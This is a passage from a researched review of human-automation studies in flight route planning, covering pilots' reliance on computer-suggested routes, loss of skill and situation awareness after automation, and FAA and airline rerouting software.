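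Those percentages combine two different problems, and only the second includes errors like the one at Cali. They are also shares of a small set of events related to flight path management, so they don't show how often using an FMS leads a crew into error. Voluntary reports have a similar limitation, because someone must notice a mistake and decide to report it. The observed flights are closer to a representative sample, although pilots may behave differently when observed. The group also found that pilots often deal with operational risks before harm occurs, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

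## Experiments in which a computer suggested routes to pilots and dispatchers

Unlike accident reports, experiments can show what the same crew would have done with different equipment, because researchers can give people the same flight and change only the tool. In the early 1990s, a team based mainly at Ohio State University did this with the Flight Planning Testbed, a program that could propose a new route when bad weather blocked the old one. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes how 30 airline pilots used the program and how some of them accepted a poor suggestion.

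### Three versions of one planning tool

The pilots were volunteers from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the program, then about as long replanning four flights that had recently taken off and had thunderstorms ahead. Everyone got the same flights in the same order. The pilots talked aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow their reasoning as well as count their choices.

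The program ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the winds and the radar picture, either current or forecast for an hour later. The other broke each route into segments and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance. The design grew out of a simulator study of five airline crews, according to Smith, Layton and McCoy's *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*.

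The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- Sketching: the pilot clicked on waypoints one at a time, and the computer worked out fuel, times and the best altitudes.
- Suggestion on request: the pilot could also set the most turbulence and precipitation to accept, and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- Automatic suggestion: the pilot had all of these tools, but a suggested route was on the screen from the start. The computer had calculated it to avoid all turbulence and precipitation.

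The pilot had the final say in every version, so even the automatic one is only at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

### Why drawing a route changed what pilots looked at

On the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook near Chicago, all 30 pilots went north around a line of storms. In each group that received the computer's suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took its route. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, only two chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

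Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single waypoint, where a pilot could either turn towards the destination or stay north for another leg. Pilots who were sketching had to click on the next point, so they zoomed in and saw that the early turn ran close to the storm's forecast position. Some of them wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north than predicted. Of the 20 pilots who received suggestions, 18 looked at the whole route on the national map and decided it was fine.

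Both routes were reasonable on this flight, so nobody made a serious mistake. The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not foresee that this would matter here. They wrote that as designers they had unintentionally copied the behaviour of the pilots in the automatic group. This bears on whether an organisation could have known that a handover was premature, because a trial that took three hours of each pilot's time revealed a problem the researchers had missed when thinking about the design in general terms.

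### Cheyenne to San Antonio

The third flight had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, two minutes earlier for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. It could go around them to the east or the west. The eastern route passed between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged while the aircraft was between them. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm cell. Layton and colleagues considered the eastern route a very poor choice and thought the western route was much better.

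The researchers built this flight from real weather data and included it because the computer would get it wrong. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a gap between two forecast storms as clear air and did not account for the chance that the gap would close.

The program suggested a worse route when the pilot set stricter weather limits. It proposed the western route if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, and the eastern route if the pilot allowed neither. The automatic version always used the strict setting. The made-up planner for the Dallas flight had the same fault.

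One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically.

The recordings show that pilots in the automatic group kept thinking after they had an answer. Nine of the ten worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could ask for a suggestion. One pilot in the automatic group, whom the researchers call A9, first compared the suggestion with the original route. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over its last third, and accepted the suggestion. In the interview afterwards he said he would have preferred to go west.

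Several others in the group followed much the same steps. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects, in which a person drops an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing all its advantages and drawbacks against those of the alternatives. The turbulence was a real drawback, but a pilot could address it. C8, a pilot in the request group, also found turbulence on a western route, raised the altitude of the affected leg and went west. The pilots who had ruled out the west saw no other plausible route, so they chose the one the computer had supplied. They showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the forecast for the eastern gap was wrong.

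A pilot could also make this mistake without any suggestion. S6, in the sketching group, chose his route south one waypoint at a time. He made the first turn to stay clear of a nearby storm, and that put him on the eastern side. He never compared the whole route with a western one, which he too later said was clearly better.

For these reasons, Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as an explanation. They call it shallow because it describes the outcome but not what the pilots looked at, in what order, or why they didn't rule out the poor route. The remedy depends on the explanation. If pilots trusted the computer too much, an airline could warn them to trust it less, though after the Cali crash, Aeronautica Civil thought similar advice might not work. If the display steers pilots away from the evidence they need, someone has to redesign it.

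Their account is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't rule out automation bias. The pilots in the automatic group did consider evidence, but they counted it against the western route and hardly at all against the computer's suggestion. A person can work hard on a decision and still accept the machine's option without testing it.

### Flights on which the computer was right

The second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, supports the opposite case. A line of storms lay across the route, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. The southern part of the line looked smaller, which made south seem the natural way round. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and burned about 3 percent more fuel. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. The computer included the winds in its calculation, and 19 of the 20 pilots who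 could get its suggestions went north.

Sketching a route was also hard on the flight to San Antonio. Two pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another drew a detour east around the whole storm area that needed 24 percent more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues conclude that telling designers to avoid automation so that people stay involved is too simple, because people who do everything themselves also miss things.

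Sending a flight between two severe storms is a far more serious error than wasting a few percent of its fuel, because it puts everyone on board at risk rather than just costing the airline money. Which version is better overall depends on how often each situation comes up, and an experiment with four hand-picked flights can't show that.

The last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no objectively right route. Passing north of an isolated storm near Dallas saved about 3 minutes and 2 percent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots normally try to pass on the upwind side. Ten of the 30 pilots went south to be safer, giving more weight to risk than the others did. For a program to suggest one route, risk must be weighted against time and fuel before the pilot has considered the trade-off.

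The pilots liked the testbed. One praised it with the words "It's like delegating responsibility."

### How much groups of ten can prove

The table gives the main choice on each flight. The last column gives the probability, calculated exactly from the counts, that the pilots would divide at least this unevenly by chance if the three versions made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5 percent.

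| Flight | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland–Northbrook | Computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Oakland–Joliet | Faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9% |
| Cheyenne–San Antonio | Poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 | 45% |
| Albuquerque–New Orleans | Shorter northern side | 5 | 5 | 7 | 72% |

Layton and colleagues used a chi-square test, an approximation that is less reliable for groups this small. They found significant differences on the first flight (p-value below 0.4 percent) and the second (below 4.4 percent). They reported no test for the final choices on the flight to San Antonio. A chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 30 percent, which is not significant either. They did find a significant difference in how many pilots on that flight explored routes on more than one side of the storms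 (below 2.2 percent).

The best-known result is among the weakest statistically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA-funded report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. The suggestion may still have done harm, because a comparison between groups of ten will often miss a real effect of this size. The recordings add evidence beyond the counts, because they show individual pilots returning to the suggested route after rejecting the alternative.

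The study was also limited because the pilots worked alone on a desktop computer, without a second pilot, a dispatcher or any danger. They used the program for only one session, so the results don't show how years of good suggestions might change their habits, or how well they would plan if they lost access to it.

### The same flights for dispatchers

A dispatcher who checks a captain's choice of route can protect the flight from a bad computer suggestion, but only if the dispatcher doesn't make the same mistake as the captain. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who used the same three versions of the program.

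*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) drew on 57 pilots and dispatchers. It found that seeing a suggestion early in their own work on a problem could change how people understood the situation and judged the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The paper presents this as a difficulty for the usual "safety valve" in such systems, which is to leave the final decision to an expert. If a captain and a dispatcher both start from the same computer-suggested route, they are not checking it independently.

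### Helicopter pilots who felt surest of the worst display

*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes a more recent experiment, in which eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. They had to fly by hand to a series of points while avoiding circular areas of bad weather, keeping the distance short and watching their fuel. The pilots' experience varied widely, from about 100 flying hours upwards.

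Each pilot used three displays. The plain one showed a map with the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The advisory display added one recommended route, the shortest safe one with no more than a single turn. The constraint-based display showed the limits within which a pilot could choose, and left the choice open. It shaded every place where the pilot could safely make a single turn, and drew ellipses around the direct path to show how much distance a turn would add. This works because, for all turning points on one ellipse,

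distance to the turn + distance from the turn to the target = direct distance + a fixed extra

The ellipses stood for 1, 2, 3 and 4 extra kilometres. A pilot could select one, point the helicopter's nose at a spot on it, and set the turn there.

Both aids used the same program, which tested a grid of about 20,000 possible turning points. The researchers created two situations that the program could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two weather areas and needed two turns, so the program never tested it. In the other, a new weather area appeared on the map during the flight, but the program did not include it in its calculation. The new area always made it shorter to go round the opposite way. Each pilot faced both situations with each display, which gave 16 decisions per display.

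The pilots found the best route in 6 of 16 cases with the advisory display, compared with 14 of 16 with either the plain map or the constraint-based display. The difference was clearest at the gap, and it was statistically significant there. All eight pilots flew through the gap with the plain map and seven did with the constraint-based display, but only two did with the advisory display. When new weather appeared, four of the eight pilots with the advisory display took the longer route. The p-value for that result was 0.018, which missed the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set because they were making five comparisons.

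In this experiment, the best route was the shortest safe one. No pilot followed the advice into bad weather, but when the recommended route crossed a new weather area, half of the pilots kept to its general direction and added a detour, although turning the other way would have been shorter. Friesen and colleagues think the recommendation may have primed the pilots, so that they based their next attempt on it even when it was obviously wrong.

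The advisory display also affected the pilots' fuel estimates. On the course without surprise weather, pilots never overestimated how much of the remaining course they could complete when using the advisory display, but they did so four times with the plain map and five times with the constraint-based display. When surprise weather appeared, three of the seven pilots with usable estimates overestimated their ability to finish the leg with the advisory display, while none did with the plain map. All three had taken the longer route. With so few pilots, the difference between displays was not significant.

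Even so, the pilots rated the advisory display highest, and by the widest margin when new weather had made its advice wrong. The questionnaire asked how confident they felt using each display, so the ratings reflect confidence at least as much as preference. Most pilots did not realise they had chosen worse routes, especially when they had missed the gap. An airline or manufacturer that relied on pilots' opinions in a trial could have picked the display that led to the worst decisions.

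### What might help, and the evidence for it

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single best route overall, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder point out in *Weasel*, a paper on a military planning tool, that the testbed's researchers had tested neither this idea nor a related one, in which the computer criticises a plan that the person has made. The flight to San Antonio gives some reason to doubt the value of showing several routes. A9 had been given the eastern route and had worked out a western one, but he still chose badly because he rejected the better route on a single criterion. Layton and colleagues also warned that people might focus on the options shown and miss a better one that the computer had left out.

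Dispatchers can now compare several routes at once in their ordinary work. Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026) describes an update to the Skywise planning software that fully calculates each route, where dispatchers used to rely on estimates. More accurate figures should help with mistakes like the overlooked winds on the flight to Joliet, but they would not have helped on the flight to San Antonio, where the calculation did not include the danger.

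Timing may matter more than the number of routes. According to Hayes and colleagues, poor suggestions in the testbed experiments seemed to do less harm when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer. Letting pilots request a route with a button does not guarantee that they will explore first. Pilots in the request group explored the least on the flight to San Antonio, and three of them chose the eastern route, only one fewer than in the automatic group. A stronger design would withhold the suggestion until the pilot had sketched something, if there was time.

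The Delft experiment is the most direct test of showing constraints. The constraint-based display avoided the harm the advice caused, but pilots made no better decisions with it than with the plain map. Friesen and colleagues had expected it to do best when new weather appeared, because the ellipses stayed correct even when the shaded area did not. Some pilots found it hard to learn, and one complained that "you must calculate and do too much." More training might help, but the study did not test that. A constraint display can also hide a good route if someone sets the limits badly. Layton and colleagues proposed dimming every segment with more than light turbulence, which might have dimmed part of the western route to San Antonio.

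They also proposed a warning when a route comes too close to a developing storm, or a rule that stops the computer from suggesting such a route. They did not test this either. The program would not need a full account of how forecasts go wrong, because a minimum distance from forecast storms could have excluded the eastern route. Someone would still have to choose that distance, and if it were too large, the program would rule out sensible routes or produce warnings that pilots learn to ignore.

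More recent work looks for ways to help pilots before they have to choose. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) discusses a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, who treated a diversion to another airport as a process that begins in normal flight, when pilots already keep a backup plan in mind. Unobtrusive hints throughout the flight looked promising in that study, but *Beyond Recommendations* notes that few researchers have compared such approaches with ordinary recommendations. In *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, Djartov and Würfel (2025) take the more traditional approach, with an AI system that advises pilots on which airport to choose in an emergency.

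*Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (Reitsma, 2025) examines flights with a reduced crew, where one pilot may have to do work that two now share. The proposed system gathers and analyzes most of the information about the flight plan, and the pilot makes the final decision. This avoids showing the pilot a finished answer too early. But a pilot who no longer collects the weather information is less likely to notice when the system has left out a storm.

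## Experiments on what people can still do after the machine has been deciding

The pilots in the Flight Planning Testbed could always set the computer's route aside and work out their own. They had planned routes throughout their careers, and they had the weather information in front of them. Someone who takes over after a machine has been choosing for a long time may have neither advantage. Their skill at choosing routes can fade over years, and after an hour of looking elsewhere they may not know where the storms are or which airports are still within reach. These losses need different remedies, because training can restore the skill but can't supply current information about the flight.

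### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to cause both losses. Most of her examples came from industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and stepped in when something went wrong. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, often including taking over in an emergency. Emergencies demand more skill than normal operation, but automation has removed the routine work that kept operators skilled.

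Part of an operator's skill is physical. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. The knowledge needed to work out a new strategy fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never get the same experience.

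Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants, she noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This gave them predictions and half-made decisions, which are more useful than raw readings when something changes. Someone who takes over suddenly has neither. In the Dallas example, the crew and dispatcher could have spent all 25 minutes before the new storms catching up.

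Watching the machine does not reliably keep people prepared. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can.

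That claim is too strong for routes, because a dispatcher can compare a route with a newer radar picture without repeating the planner's calculation. But researchers can test predictions from the rest of her argument, most simply by letting a computer decide for a while and then taking it away.

### Removing the computer's help

Researchers call the difficulty of taking back control from a machine the out-of-the-loop problem. According to *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), people who are not actively controlling a system are often slower to respond when something goes wrong, and may not know what to do once they notice.

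Some early work used route choice. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, gave 45 US Air Force pilots and 45 students problems about car journeys. In one, the driver was late, could afford only four gallons of fuel, and had to choose between a freeway, a two-lane highway and a smaller road. A simulated expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, gave the three roads probabilities of 25, 63 and 12 percent. People decided fastest when they saw the program's confidence as high, medium or low instead of as a number.

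That experiment left the program in place, but in 1995 the same two researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, gave people different degrees of control over it, and then made it fail. The more the system had been doing, the longer people tended to take to make decisions after the failure. They also had less situation awareness, the researchers' term for knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions, and people who had kept some control did better than those who had handed over everything. The researchers attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working through it.

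Kaber and Endsley then studied which part of the work a person needs to keep. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. There were always too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing four jobs between the student and the computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out.

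Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed back full control three times, at random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when student and computer generated the options together, and whether the student or the computer made the final selection did not significantly affect the number. But students did worst at keeping boxes from reaching the centre when they worked entirely by hand.

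Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later paper on the same ten levels, reported that people recovered worse from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions, but had higher awareness when it had been selecting the options. The second result counts against the idea that making the choice is what keeps people alert. One possible reason for it is that busy people have more attention for the screen when the computer selects for them. Pilots in cruise are rarely that busy, so the result may not apply to route planning.

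### What eighteen experiments show together

Single experiments of this kind are small and disagree with one another. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise the best-known attempt to combine their results, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them wrote with another researcher. It pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant more automation within one of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, or automation of a later stage.

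The experiments had measured different things in different units, so the team used rankings. For each one, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. In the simplest case, with no ties,

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If recovery after a failure gets worse at every step up in automation, all the pairs are in the opposite order and the correlation is −1. The correlation is +1 if recovery gets better at every step. The team then averaged the correlations across experiments.

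| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improves results in ordinary operation and worsens them when it fails. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The 1995 navigation experiment fits the pattern well, with correlations of −0.84 for both recovery and awareness, but the 1999 results do not, because their correlation for recovery was close to zero. More automation went with worse ordinary performance in only one experiment, which was about choosing routes for uncrewed aircraft.

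The evidence is much stronger for the benefit than for the cost. The team used one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they made the prediction beforehand, but the p-value for performance after a breakdown was 0.031, and a two-sided test would double it to about 0.06, just missing the usual cutoff for significance. The rankings also did not account for the size of each effect, so a delay of one second counted as much as a delay of one minute if both were statistically significant.

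The meta-analysis is often cited for the more specific claim that the damage comes mainly when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In route planning, that is the line between showing a crew where the storms are and telling them which way to go. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the average correlation was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, much stronger than in the whole set.

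But only two of the six had measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had carried out both. The team also looked for this boundary after seeing the overall results, and it was one of several explanations they tried. The idea is reasonable and fits Bainbridge's point that people build up their picture of a situation by making decisions about it, but two experiments are too few to establish it as a rule for designers.

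A complete breakdown is also an unusually clear signal. The crews at Mount Erebus and Cali got no such signal, because their navigation equipment kept working. Students who know that control has just come back to them don't have to notice that something is wrong, so the laboratory results may understate the difficulty. Surprise also matters, because people tend to miss a first failure and catch later ones. A student who has had control handed back three times in ten minutes expects a fourth, while an airline pilot may go years without having it handed back.

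### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and professionals might cope better. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the test, a valve failed to close.

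Crews with more automation did not handle the fault worse, and their measured awareness went up. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they had written that twenty years of realistic simulator studies had given them little confidence that such models could predict performance.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else, because the valve failed but the procedure system helping the crews did not. Such a system might well improve how crews manage faults for as long as it is available. They also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure ordinary performance, and with eight crews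 in each condition, it could have missed a real effect.

The first objection is right about the lumberjack model, and it limits what the study can show about a crew whose planner has failed. The result still matters for route choice because a storm forming across a flight path is like the stuck valve, in that conditions have changed but the automation still works. The study gives some reason to think that trained crews with good automation can handle that kind of surprise.

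The crews themselves were less confident, and reported more trouble keeping in touch with the process at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these answers too little weight. Self-reports are weak evidence about performance, but the nuclear crews were warning about their automation, whereas the Delft helicopter pilots overrated their tool. Professionals may notice that they have less spare capacity before their results get worse. Wickens and colleagues, who have a model to defend, still describe its application to real work as an open question.

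### Skills that fade over years

An experiment that lasts an hour or two can show that people have lost track of a situation, but researchers need to study people who have relied on a machine for much longer to find out whether they have lost a skill.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but largely intact, even among those who said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding on the next navigational step. The crew at Cali needed those abilities when the flight management system confused them. The study did not follow the same pilots from early in their careers, so it cannot show how good they once were at these tasks. But the contrast between the two kinds of skill is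 useful because public concern about automated cockpits is mostly about hand-flying.

Bainbridge had expected physical skills to deteriorate along with mental ones. Hand-flying may have held up better because pilots overlearn it in training and regain some of the skill at every takeoff and landing, whereas they rarely have to work out their position unaided when the map display is working.

For drivers, the evidence on satellite navigation and memory is mostly correlational. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had used satellite navigation more over their lives did worse on tests of spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Two further findings suggest that this is not simply because people with a poor sense of direction use the devices more. The heavier users did not say they had turned to the devices for that reason, and in a small group retested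 three years later, those who had used them more in between had declined more. But nobody assigned the drivers to use the devices, so something else in their lives, such as driving more often in unfamiliar places, could account for both the heavier use and the poorer memory.

Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk routes in an unfamiliar area with a satellite navigation device, with a paper map, or after someone had shown them the way. Afterwards, the people with the device made larger errors about directions and drew poorer maps than those who had been shown the way. Following instructions therefore seems to hinder people from learning a place. There is much less evidence that it also weakens their general ability to learn places.

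The same two questions arise when programmers delegate work to AI, and the better evidence is again about learning. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had programmers complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant understood the library less well when tested afterwards, and on average they were not significantly faster. Among those with the assistant, people who handed over the whole task learned little, while those who asked for explanations and kept thinking the problem through learned much more.

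This is a failure to gain a skill, not the loss of one that an experienced programmer already has, but it is relevant to Bainbridge's concern about successors. A senior programmer who reviews an AI's plan for a database can draw on years of designing databases and seeing them break. A beginner who has delegated that work from the start lacks that experience, and a company may not notice the difference until the senior programmers leave.

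*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established effects such as the lumberjack effect only with trained operators doing well-defined tasks, and treats it as an open question whether these effects extend to users of generative AI. "Trained" often meant a student who had practised for a short time, so the gap between those operators and untrained users may be smaller than it sounds. The difference in the tasks is larger. A student in the laboratory knew every kind of box that could appear, but a programmer may have to take over an approach they would never have thought of.

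### Practice and staying involved

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If that was impractical, she wrote, their employer had to provide a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training should cover general ways of solving problems as well as set responses to known faults.

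Casner's results help airlines decide what pilots should practise. Hand-flying more approaches with the map display on exercises the skill that had held up best. An airline would do more for route choice by switching the map off in a simulator, moving the aircraft somewhere unexpected, and asking the crew where they are and what they would do next. Dispatchers could do the equivalent by planning a rerouting by hand before seeing the computer's answer. None of these experiments compared different amounts of practice, so they don't show whether an hour a month is better than a day a year.

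To understand the current situation, a person has to do some of the deciding while the machine is working, because practice does not provide that understanding. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation kept more of their navigational skill, though engaged pilots may also be better pilots to begin with. The 1995 navigation experiment is consistent with this, and the meta-analysis gives some support to leaving people a part in selecting actions if recovery from failures is a serious concern. It found no middle level of automation that keeps all the benefits without drawbacks.

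Keeping people involved can also make results worse. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid did so because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Kaber and Endsley's students did worse when they generated options jointly with the computer. In research Bainbridge cites, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Taking work away from a busy person can therefore improve their decisions about where to go.

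The harder cases are those in which the machine chooses well for months and the person has little to do. Bainbridge argued against adding false failures to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting the system. She preferred alarms for rare events, and automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing problem. She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. All of this costs money. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice, but that is also where the spending is hardest to justify.

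## The FAA's SMART system for rerouting flights

In September 2026 the FAA began using software called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) to suggest new routes for scheduled airliners. In the Flight Planning Testbed, one pilot or dispatcher saw the computer's route and decided alone, whereas a SMART suggestion passes through several offices, most of which can reject it. The protection this gives depends on what each office knows. American aviation had already seen in the 1990s the effects of moving a decision to people who lacked the information to make it.

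### Who chooses an airliner's route

The captain and dispatcher agree on a route, but they plan one flight at a time and know little about what other airlines intend. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) describes the FAA staff who manage the rest of the traffic. Controllers do the tactical work of keeping aircraft apart and clearing each change of route. Traffic managers at regional facilities watch how many aircraft are heading for the same airspace and restrict the flow if there are too many. The Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, does this for the whole country.

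The FAA's list of restrictions that the Command Center may use includes reroutes, minimum spacing between aircraft on the same path, delay programs that hold flights on the ground to slow the rate of arrivals at a crowded airport, and ground stops, which keep flights from leaving at all. A dispatcher can therefore pick a good route and find that it is closed or that the flight must wait an hour to use it.

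Dividing the work this way keeps each job small enough for one person, but the people making a decision may not have the relevant facts. In one case that Smith and colleagues examined, a crew and a controller agreed on a tactical change in flight while the dispatcher had the weather data that should have decided the matter, creating a serious safety hazard. Showing crews the wider weather picture could help, but the researchers warned that crews might then call their dispatchers less often, which would weaken the check that two separate opinions provide.

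### How the airlines gained the choice in the 1990s

The FAA used to direct most traffic along preferred routes. In the early 1990s it set up the National Route Program, under which an airline could ask for an exception and a traffic manager would grant or refuse it. Smith, Billings and colleagues, in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Work in the National Airspace System*, call this management by permission. The program saved the airlines a lot of fuel and time. Because every request required a conversation, dispatchers also learned where the bottlenecks were, and traffic managers learned what the airlines needed. But the conversations took staff time, and the airlines thought the traffic managers were too cautious.

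In 1995 the FAA began automatically accepting the routes airlines wanted to fly unless conditions called for central control, an approach known as management by exception. The change resembles the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, with the airline in the computer's place, because a route then went ahead unless somebody objected.

Smith and colleagues found that airlines gained from the change, but less than they could have. Dispatchers now controlled the route but lacked the traffic managers' knowledge of congestion, and they no longer had a reason to call and ask. The researchers helped develop a tool that compared past flights with their plans. One display shows a flight from Chicago to Atlanta in April 1998 that burned about 14,000 pounds of fuel instead of the planned 11,800 and landed 21 minutes later than planned. A dispatcher who never talks to traffic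 managers could easily attribute such a result to bad luck and file the same plan the next day.

Better information could not solve every problem, because airlines compete. Smith and colleagues describe westbound flights that cross the departure routes out of New York at high altitude. One such flight at a busy time can delay departures by 10 to 15 percent. The airline that files the route saves fuel, but other airlines may bear most of the delay. The researchers concluded that some decisions need a neutral referee, which can still leave airlines plenty of choice.

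When traffic managers in New York expected the high-altitude airspace north of the city to overload, they used to stop all northbound departures, often for about 45 minutes. Under a newer procedure, they instead asked two to four short flights to stay at 22,000 feet. Airlines could exempt particular flights beforehand, such as those without enough fuel to fly low. For the flights kept low, the choice of altitude moved back from the airlines to the FAA, because only the traffic managers had live data on which ones to pick.

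### Alaska Airlines and Flyways

Airlines have meanwhile been buying better tools for their own dispatchers. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, describes how Alaska Airlines uses Flyways, a program from a small company, Air Space Intelligence. Alaska operates about 1,500 flights a day and in 2021 became the first airline to use the program. Flyways combines data on traffic, winds and weather, predicts the conditions a flight will meet, and suggests routes that might be more efficient. The dispatcher can try out alternatives and chooses the route. Delta and United have since become customers.

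Alaska reports that Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel a year and cuts flying time by tens of thousands of hours. These figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the time saved were only 10,000 hours, the fuel saved would be 100 gallons per hour, and a Boeing 737, the airline's main aircraft, burns several times that. Many of the quicker routes may have used nearly as much fuel as the ones they replaced, or the airline may count time and fuel in different ways. Either way, the totals are too imprecise to measure how good the suggestions are.

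Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's operations control, told Rose that dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round fairly quickly once they saw results. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often they accept a suggestion or whether they reject the right ones. Their approval also may not mean the tool is helping them, since the Delft helicopter pilots liked their tool best when it misled them.

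Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, has said that the hardest part was changing habits. Dispatchers who had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from static displays now had to make them from a prediction. Unlike a radar picture of current traffic, a prediction can show congestion before it forms, but it is harder to check because there is nothing to compare it with until the predicted hour arrives.

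### From a contract to all 22 centres

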